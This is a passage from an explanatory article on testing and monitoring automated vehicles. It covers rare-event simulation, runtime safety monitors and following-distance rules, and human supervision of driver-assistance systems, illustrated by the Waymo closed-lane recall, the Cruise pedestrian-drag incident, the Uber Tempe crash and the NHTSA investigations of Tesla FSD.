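The condition about equal weights matters a lot. If one of those 100 failures has a weight of 0.1, because the test makes its conditions only 10 times as common as in reality, not 10,000 times, the estimate becomes eleven times as large. If the test misses that failure, the estimate stays low and looks precise. Long drives make this worse because the ratios from each moment are multiplied together to give the drive's weight. Over 50 moments with ratios of either 0.8 or 1.2, that weight can range from about 0.00001 to 9,000.

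*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) used recorded lane changes to test a modelled car against drivers who cut in front of it, and reported speed-ups of 2,000 to 20,000 times. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete driving system in motorway traffic and achieved a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain simulation.

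Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a real car in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature. They trained simulated background drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres, using only the critical moments in the training data. This also limits the number of moments at which the weights can drift. The real car then drove among these simulated drivers on a motorway track and an urban track. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

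These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the possible speed-up is smaller when failures are more common. In the example above, testing a car that fails once in 1,000 drives would take 100,000 plain drives, so the same test would be only ten times faster.

### Closed-loop simulators and benchmarks

All of these searches need closed-loop simulation, because in a replayed recording the car's mistakes don't affect what happens next.

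CARLA's computer-generated streets give testers full control over the scene, but the images look artificial. Reconstructed scenes like AlpaSim's look more realistic, but once the car leaves the recorded path, the software has to estimate what the cameras would see. A car that makes a serious mistake leaves that path quickly.

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) propose a substitute for closed-loop simulation that needs less computation. They generate views from many nearby positions in advance, test the planner on each, and give more weight to positions it would probably reach. The scores explained about 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70 percent for the best earlier method without a closed loop. The closed-loop results also came from simulation, so this comparison does not show how well the scores predict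 performance on the road.

The newest simulators generate scenes themselves. In February 2026, Waymo presented its Waymo World Model, which is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera and lidar data. It can create scenes that Waymo's fleet has almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

Benchmarks are good for comparing models but usually too small to measure rare failures well. NVIDIA's closed-loop test of Alpamayo, for instance, had 75 scenarios. A car that passed all 75 could still fail in nearly 4 percent of such scenarios, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula.

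### Unreal failures and missing ones

The main objection to simulated testing is that it may find failures that would not occur with a real car and miss some that would. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They selected pedestrian scenarios from simulation and repeated them with a real car on a test track. On the track, 62.5 percent of the scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3 percent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

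More than a third of the simulated failures did not occur in reality. These false alarms waste engineers' time, but engineers can discover them by repeating the scenario on the track. The car also failed on the track in 6.7 percent of the scenarios it had handled well in simulation. These failures are more worrying because engineers don't normally repeat such scenarios on the track.

One way researchers measure the realism of simulated images is to run the same perception software on real and simulated images of a scene and compare what it detects. Simulated images that look convincing to a person can still change the software's behaviour, and crude ones may be good enough.

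Another way to check a simulator is to compare how its traffic moves with how real traffic moves. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) had each simulator produce 32 possible eight-second continuations of a recorded scene. The score depends on how probable the real continuation would be among them, judged by features such as speed, distance to other vehicles and staying on the road. This rewards a simulator for reproducing the variety of real driving. But most of the scenes are uneventful, so a simulator could score well and still get near-collisions wrong.

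Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) addressed that gap in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*. They compared the rate and types of simulated crashes with records of real ones. That is closer to what a stress test needs, but few places have recorded enough crashes for such a comparison.

Importance sampling cannot correct an unrealistic simulator. If road crews leave wide gaps between cones ten times as often as p(x) assumes, the estimated rate of failures caused by wide gaps will be ten times too low, however many drives the computer simulates. And if the simulator contains no wide gaps at all, neither importance sampling nor a learning agent will find the failures they cause.

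### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's freeway incidents show how hard it is to confirm that a fix has worked.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
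| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to get past a police traffic break on Highway 280; Waymo updates its software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter coned-off freeway lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

The June software addressed both causes Waymo had named. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The report does not describe how Waymo tested these changes.

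Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. According to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered closed lanes. NHTSA is looking into a similar problem with an update that was supposed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

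None of the closed-lane events in the November recall involved a collision or an injury, according to Claims Journal. A safety record that counted only crashes would therefore omit them. The mileage argument becomes much more useful if entering a closed lane counts as a failure. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If the fleet drove as much as before, about 14 days without an incident would have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate had fallen.

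Even that is too optimistic, because it treats the incidents as independent. All the cars run much the same software, so a layout that one car misreads will often be misread by others. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and all seven of the May incidents also happened on a single day. It would be better to count closures than cars, which means a longer wait.

Stress tests would have been a natural way to check the June fix before the cars returned. Waymo said the software may have given other hazards too much priority in the May incidents, so the tests could start there. A catalogue could combine coned lanes with different hazards in the open lane, and adaptive stress testing could search for the most likely combination that still sent the car between the cones.

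Lee and colleagues also describe a variant that runs two versions of a system side by side and looks for failures that occur only in the new one. This is useful for catching new faults in an update, but it would be the wrong test for this fix, because it would not report a closure that fooled the software both before and after June.

The police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow down all the traffic behind them, is a harder case. According to Rivers, the Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Passing slow vehicles is normally fine, and there may have been no cones or signs prohibiting it. A simulator that can generate an elephant may still lack patrol cars that behave this way, and a search could find this failure only if someone had already added them.

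The real incidents are a good test of the simulator itself. Waymo could run the June software in simulations built only from what it knew in June, and see whether a search finds closures like those of October and November. If it does, Waymo could have found the failures before the cars went back on the freeway. Otherwise, the simulator is missing something about real roadworks, and its results for the next fix deserve less trust.

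California's regulator decided that Waymo's cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The order banning them from state freeways came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for the May incidents, a spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year.

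Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Staying off freeways is also the remedy for the recall until Waymo develops a lasting one.

The California ban ends when Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo cannot collect that evidence with driverless cars on the state's freeways, because the order forbids testing them there as well as carrying passengers. Much of the evidence will probably have to come from simulation and test tracks, and the regulator will have to judge whether the simulated cones are enough like real ones.

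## Safety limits, warning signals and safe stops while driving

Stress tests miss some failures, so a car also needs protection from its planner's errors during the drive. A runtime monitor can check each plan before the car carries it out. If the monitor rejects a plan, the car needs a fallback, which can also fail.

### A simple controller that can overrule the planner

Many designs use an arrangement called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal driving but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller can do much less, perhaps only brake, but is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A monitor selects which controller drives.

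The monitor needs the planned path and information about what the safe controller can still achieve from the car's current position and speed. If it intervenes only when an obstacle is 20 metres away at 100 km/h, even a perfect safe controller will hit the obstacle. The monitor needs no information about how the planner works, but it must have its own way of detecting obstacles, because otherwise it will also miss any obstacle the planner misses.

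Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design whose safety layer has a separate obstacle detector, based on lidar and geometry instead of a neural network. In theory, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, a 75-centimetre cone is certain to show up only within 55 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 69 km/h. At 100 km/h on the motorway, the guarantee would not hold.

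The earlier design also braked for obstacles beside the lane. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the learned model's estimate of lane positions, so that it brakes hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane. They tested this in simulation with a stationary obstacle that they made the driving model fail to detect. They did ten runs for each design and position.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the lane | Trips completed, obstacle beside the lane |
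|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safety layer with lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both safety layers prevented every collision, and the lane estimates avoided most of the needless stops. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. If the lane estimates are wrong too, the car may treat an obstacle in its own lane as harmless, which can make the new design riskier than the earlier one.

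Some simulations give the safe controller information that a real car would not have. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the controller that takes over from a vision-language-action model receives a detailed map and the true positions of all other road users.

A check for obstacles would not have stopped Waymo's cars from entering closed lanes either, because the gaps between the cones were empty. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime filters mainly check local safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The paper's framework also checks whether a command keeps the vehicle out of restricted areas and able to finish its trip. This works for a closed lane only if the car has data showing that the lane is closed.

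### A rule for following distance

The monitor also needs a precise limit to enforce. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The authors, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind, into formulas. The minimum distance to a car ahead travelling in the same direction is

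d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- d: the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- v: the speed of the rear car, which has to obey the rule
- u: the speed of the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b: the least the rear car will brake afterwards
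- B: the hardest the front car is assumed to brake

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at b = 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 12.75 metres and reaches 26 m/s. It then needs 26² / (2 × 4) = 84.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25² / (2 × 8) = 39.1 metres. The safe gap is 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres.

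If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the car ahead if their assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a proof for this lengthwise part of the model in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The planner can be arbitrarily complex because the rule only limits how the car may accelerate and brake.

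The proof assumes that the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². If it brakes harder, perhaps because it has better brakes, the rear car may hit it. Allowing for 10 m/s² raises the safe gap to 66 metres, and allowing for a car that stops on the spot raises it to 97 metres. Such caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle on reasonable values. The rear car's brakes matter even more. If it can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the gap must be 86 metres.

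The formula also takes the gap and both speeds as given. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by requiring independent sensor systems that can each detect an object. If all of them miss the car ahead, the vehicle cannot apply the formula to it.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes and uncertain models

Other monitors therefore look for signs that a model's output is unreliable. A novelty detector learns which patterns of internal numbers were common when the model processed its training data. It then gives each new scene a score:

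novelty = −log p(z)

where z is the model's internal numbers for the scene and p(z) is how probable they would have been in training. But unfamiliar scenes are not always difficult. A bright pink lorry is unusual and easy to avoid, whereas a model may misread an ordinary-looking lane with a few cones in it.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a lane is closed. If all five give 0.5, the image may be ambiguous, perhaps because the cones are far away. Estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same average, but the disagreement suggests that the networks were not trained on enough similar scenes. More training data could reduce the disagreement but would not make distant cones clearer. Networks trained on the same recordings can also all give the same wrong answer.

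Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a safety margin. Suppose a model predicts where the van in the next lane will be in two seconds. Engineers take 999 recorded situations that the model did not train on and measure the error in each prediction. If the 950th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the next van will be within 1.8 metres of its predicted position with a probability of at least 95 percent. For n recorded situations and an accepted miss rate α, the margin is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

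This works with any prediction model, but only if new situations come from the same mix as the recorded ones, which may not be true on an unfamiliar road. The 95 percent is also an average over all situations. If 2 percent of situations involve roadworks, the margin could hold in only 46 percent of those and 96 percent of the rest.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors on real driving data. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5. On LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images, the best novelty detector scored 0.729. A monitor trained to recognise failures from the network's internal numbers scored 0.780, and one that used only the finished lane map scored 0.825.

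The result was similar for VAD, an end-to-end planner. A monitor with access to its internal numbers scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal numbers to the simpler monitor did not clearly improve it. A carmaker may therefore be able to monitor another company's planner without access to its internal numbers.

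In the VAD test, a plan counted as a failure if its path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's. Such a gap is not necessarily dangerous. Speed may predict these failures partly because errors grow when a car covers more ground. Advani and colleagues also tried other definitions of failure, including closeness to other road users and contact with the road edge, and again found no clear benefit from the internal numbers.

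A monitor with a good score still misses many failures. When the best LaneSegNet monitor was used to discard the riskiest 40 percent of images, 23 percent of the remaining images still had lanes that were off by more than half a metre on average.

### Why most alarms can be false

If a monitor checks a car once a second and gives a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 checks, it will give one about every 2.8 hours on average. If all 4,488 of Waymo's cars drove at once with this monitor, the fleet would have a false alarm about every 2.2 seconds.

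Suppose that the car makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 90 percent of them. In 1,000 hours there would be 360 false alarms and on average 0.9 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 400 would be correct. A car that stopped at every alarm would create a new danger on the motorway.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every three years if the checks were independent, but a cause such as glare usually lasts longer than one check, so it can trigger both alarms. At 25 m/s, the car would also travel another 25 metres during the extra second of waiting.

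*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the predicted movements of other road users with their actual movements, to detect quickly when the pattern of errors changes. Engineers choose the average time between false alarms, and the method is designed to keep the worst-case detection delay short within that limit. A longer time between false alarms generally means a longer delay.

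In *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a network predicts movements that have already happened, so the monitor can check the predictions without waiting. The test used 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, all from a simple traffic simulator. Collisions are much rarer on real roads, so a larger share of the alarms would be false there.

### What a car can do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the car has a safer option than carrying on as before.

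| Response | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | Perception, steering and brakes that still work well enough | The problem gets worse, or faster traffic comes up from behind |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | Another vehicle hits the car, or the car blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | Perception, steering and a free space | The car keeps moving when it should not |
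| Ask a person | A driver or remote assistant who can respond in time | The answer comes too late |

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, ranked its cars' responses to faults by how much the car could still do, according to a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. With more serious faults, it completed its trip under stricter limits or pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane.

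These responses were for equipment and software that had stopped working properly. A separate system chose what to do after a collision.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her with a front wheel. Exponent reconstructed what followed:

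| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Exponent found that the root cause of this second movement was the software's misclassification of a frontal collision as a side collision. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was designed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software reject the position.

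Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. The software had assessed the situation incorrectly without malfunctioning, so a monitor that checked only for malfunctions would have detected no problem when the car set off again. The pedestrian's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not track them after the impact.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a minimal risk condition does not have to be the option with the least risk. Pulling over usually protects a stopped car from traffic, but in this case it injured a woman who would have been safer if the car had stayed where it was. The mismatch in wheel speeds, which had nothing to do with detecting people, probably prevented worse injuries. Without it, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

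It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It started half a second later. Koopman argues that the car had earlier warning signs, because it had tracked her as she stopped in front of the approaching Nissan. Its planner compared her predicted path and the Nissan's with its own but did not account for a possible collision between her and the Nissan. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also checks the car against one road user at a time, so its following-distance rule would not have predicted that collision either.

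The car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, which was too soon to ask a person. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the updated collision detection would have kept the car stationary in this incident. Koopman proposes a broader safeguard, under which a car that has probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of them should not move again without approval from remote staff. That rule could have kept the car still even if the software had made the same mistake about where it hit the pedestrian.

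## Supervision by a driver who must watch the road

A Level 2 car relies on its driver to watch the road and step in before a mistake does harm. Koopman's rule for robotaxis would bring in a person much later, after the car had probably hit somebody.

Supervising an automated car is a different job from driving. Someone who is steering makes small corrections constantly and can feel what each one does, whereas a supervising driver may do nothing for an hour and then has to notice the moment a correction is needed. Supervising also differs from the role of a fallback-ready user, who may read until the car requests a takeover.

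The case for supervision is that people and software tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. To catch one of the car's mistakes, the driver has to be watching when it begins, recognise it while there is still time to act, and make a correction that improves the situation.

### Why a better system can have a worse supervisor

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial and report each time it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 percent in the second. Drivers may stay attentive longer because a road is more interesting than a dial, but a car also has more distractions.

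People are worse at detecting rare things, even when they are not tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the problems of supervising automation in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. The operator has to monitor for rare faults, which people do badly, and take over using skills that fade through lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, but car owners usually get very little training.

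It doesn't follow that better software makes the combination less safe. The number of uncorrected errors is the number of errors multiplied by the share the driver misses, as in this invented example:

| | Dangerous errors per million km | Share missed by the driver | Uncorrected errors per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older software | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Newer software, driver less attentive | 10 | 30% | 3 |
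| Newer software, driver much less attentive | 10 | 60% | 6 |

A carmaker that measures only the first column cannot tell which of the last two rows describes its customers.

### Where drivers look, and what they miss while looking

*A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (Morando and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on the motorway. Drivers looked away from the road for longer while Autopilot was on than after switching it off. With it on, their most frequent off-road glances were down or to the centre screen, and 22 percent of these lasted more than two seconds, the time a car takes to travel 56 metres at 100 km/h.

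Drivers' habits also change as they use a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and MIT lent cars to 20 drivers for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which controls both steering and speed. By the end of the month, these ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few to measure the size of the change reliably, but a test lasting one afternoon would have missed it.

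Drivers can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it. They had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to what the drivers expected of the automation, because they saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, likewise treats looking at the road, understanding the scene and being able to control the car as separate abilities that develop at different rates.

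### How much time the driver has

A system that drives less like a careful person is harder to supervise, even if it always stops in time. A driver who sees a hazard has to work out whether the car will deal with it, and waiting to find out leaves less time to brake. Suppose a car approaches stopped traffic at 100 km/h. It needs 129 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s², and 48 metres in an emergency stop at 8 m/s². A driver who expects gentle braking therefore has 2.9 seconds to notice that it hasn't begun and press the pedal. If the car habitually brakes late, at 5 m/s², it normally starts braking only 77 metres away, which leaves the driver about one second.

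*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the largest public collection of real interventions, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings come from openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners install themselves. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and openpilot was only recording.

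About 60 percent of these takeovers were for turns, lane changes or stops at lights and signs, so a takeover doesn't necessarily mean the car made a mistake. Wang and Zhou focused on 6,206 cases in which the driver continued along the lane or behind another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6 percent of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

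They then measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

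This looks as if drivers were making things worse, but some of the decline is unavoidable. With a gap s and a closing speed c, time to collision starts to rise only when the car slows, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than

c² / s

Time to collision starts to rise immediately only if the driver brakes harder than the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which is 3.3 m/s² for a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 m/s. A driver who brakes at 2.5 m/s² relative to the vehicle ahead will comfortably avoid the collision, yet time to collision still falls from 3.0 to 2.8 seconds before it recovers. Wang and Zhou do not know what would have happened if the automation had stayed on, but their result shows that a takeover continues after the driver has control, and that emergency braking should remain available.

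They also found that drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than a model of human braking predicted. This suggests that drivers notice when the car brakes later than they would, but adding this measure only slightly improved the prediction of takeovers.

Reviewers examined 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those 323, the other vehicle appeared in the recorded data late, inconsistently or not at all. These may have been silent failures that the driver caught, but the recordings don't identify the cause. The collection cannot show how often drivers fail to catch an error, because every clip in it begins with a takeover.

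### How a car checks that someone is watching

The older method measures torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. It is cheap and works in the dark, but it cannot detect where the driver is looking. It may also miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel or register a hanging weight as a hand. A cabin camera estimates the direction of the head and eyes and can detect a phone or closed eyelids. Some cameras fail when the driver wears sunglasses or the light is poor, and no camera would have flagged Victor's 21 drivers, because they were looking straight at the object.

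When the monitor detects inattention, the warnings escalate. In Tesla's system, prolonged inattention leads to a "Take Over Immediately" message, and if the driver still does not respond, the car slows to a stop, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence published for European regulators. In the version approved in the Netherlands, sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. Drivers who are repeatedly inattentive cannot switch the system on again for a while, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

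Lockouts give drivers a reason to respond to warnings, but the response can become a reflex. IIHS followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers learned to respond well enough to stop the warnings from escalating, and warnings that went beyond the first stage became 64 percent less common after the first week. This drop is not good evidence that they were paying more attention, because the longer they used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again once a warning stopped.

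Tesla now uses a cabin camera too. After 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether the monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The films show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many drivers the camera woke up.

Stopping the car when a driver doesn't respond can also be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live lanes. Tesla redacted the explanation of why the cars had stopped, so the public cannot tell whether driver monitoring was involved.

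### Ratings and crash records

In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including how well they monitor the driver and what they do when the driver fails to respond. Eleven were rated poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Two were rated marginal, and only Lexus Teammate was rated acceptable. The ratings assess design features, so a good rating wouldn't prove that a system prevents crashes.

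In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation for insurance data studied Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation reduces crashes. Some of the equipped cars crashed less, but they also did so in conditions where drivers were unlikely to be using the automation, so other differences between the cars or their owners may explain the reduction. Automatic emergency braking, which doesn't need a driver to supervise it, has a much better record of reducing crashes.

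### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The driver was a trained employee whose job was to watch the road, and a camera was recording her. Supervision should be more likely to work under these conditions than almost anywhere else.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 accident report:

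| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It repeatedly changes the classification, discarding her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 | It begins to slow the car and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

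The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down, with a television programme playing on her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A stopping-distance calculation supports this. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 57 metres to stop, so the operator would have had to start reacting 2.9 seconds before the impact.

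Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms were making the car brake. It relied on the operator to act if the danger was real, but the car gave no alert during that second. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, again on the assumption that the operator was watching. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

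The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It said Uber's poor oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against their complacency contributed. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one, and managers rarely looked at the cabin recordings. Afterward, Uber returned to two people and added real-time monitoring. A modern cabin camera might well have detected the operator's phone use, but daydreaming would have been much harder to detect.

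### Tesla's supervised system under investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the most ambitious test of supervision so far. It changes lanes, turns at junctions and handles traffic lights, but the driver remains responsible throughout. Tesla reports that owners have driven more than 10.5 billion kilometres with it.

Two NHTSA investigations bear on whether drivers can supervise these systems. NHTSA opened the first in October 2025 after counting 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, in which cars with FSD engaged broke traffic laws. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA asks whether unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". Some cars changed into an opposing lane with little notice, and others apparently stopped at a red light and then drove on. The red-light error is especially hard to anticipate because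 a driver who has seen the car stop has good reason to believe it has recognised the light. By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four media accounts, according to EVMagz.

The second investigation concerns glare, fog and dust, which can impair the cameras that FSD relies on. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that an update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million vehicles. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a required step before the agency can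 seek a recall. In July NHTSA asked Tesla for more information by 12 August, according to Electrek (2026).

Further crash reports are harder to interpret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records that had important details redacted. A report that the system was engaged also doesn't establish who was controlling the car. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports that investigators confirmed the driver had overridden FSD in one fatal crash.

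### Regulation 171 and the case for supervision

In Europe, a system like this needs approval before customers can use it. The main rule is UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, which covers Level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". These systems must check that the driver is engaged and, if not, issue warnings, such as requests to put hands back on the wheel or eyes back on the road.

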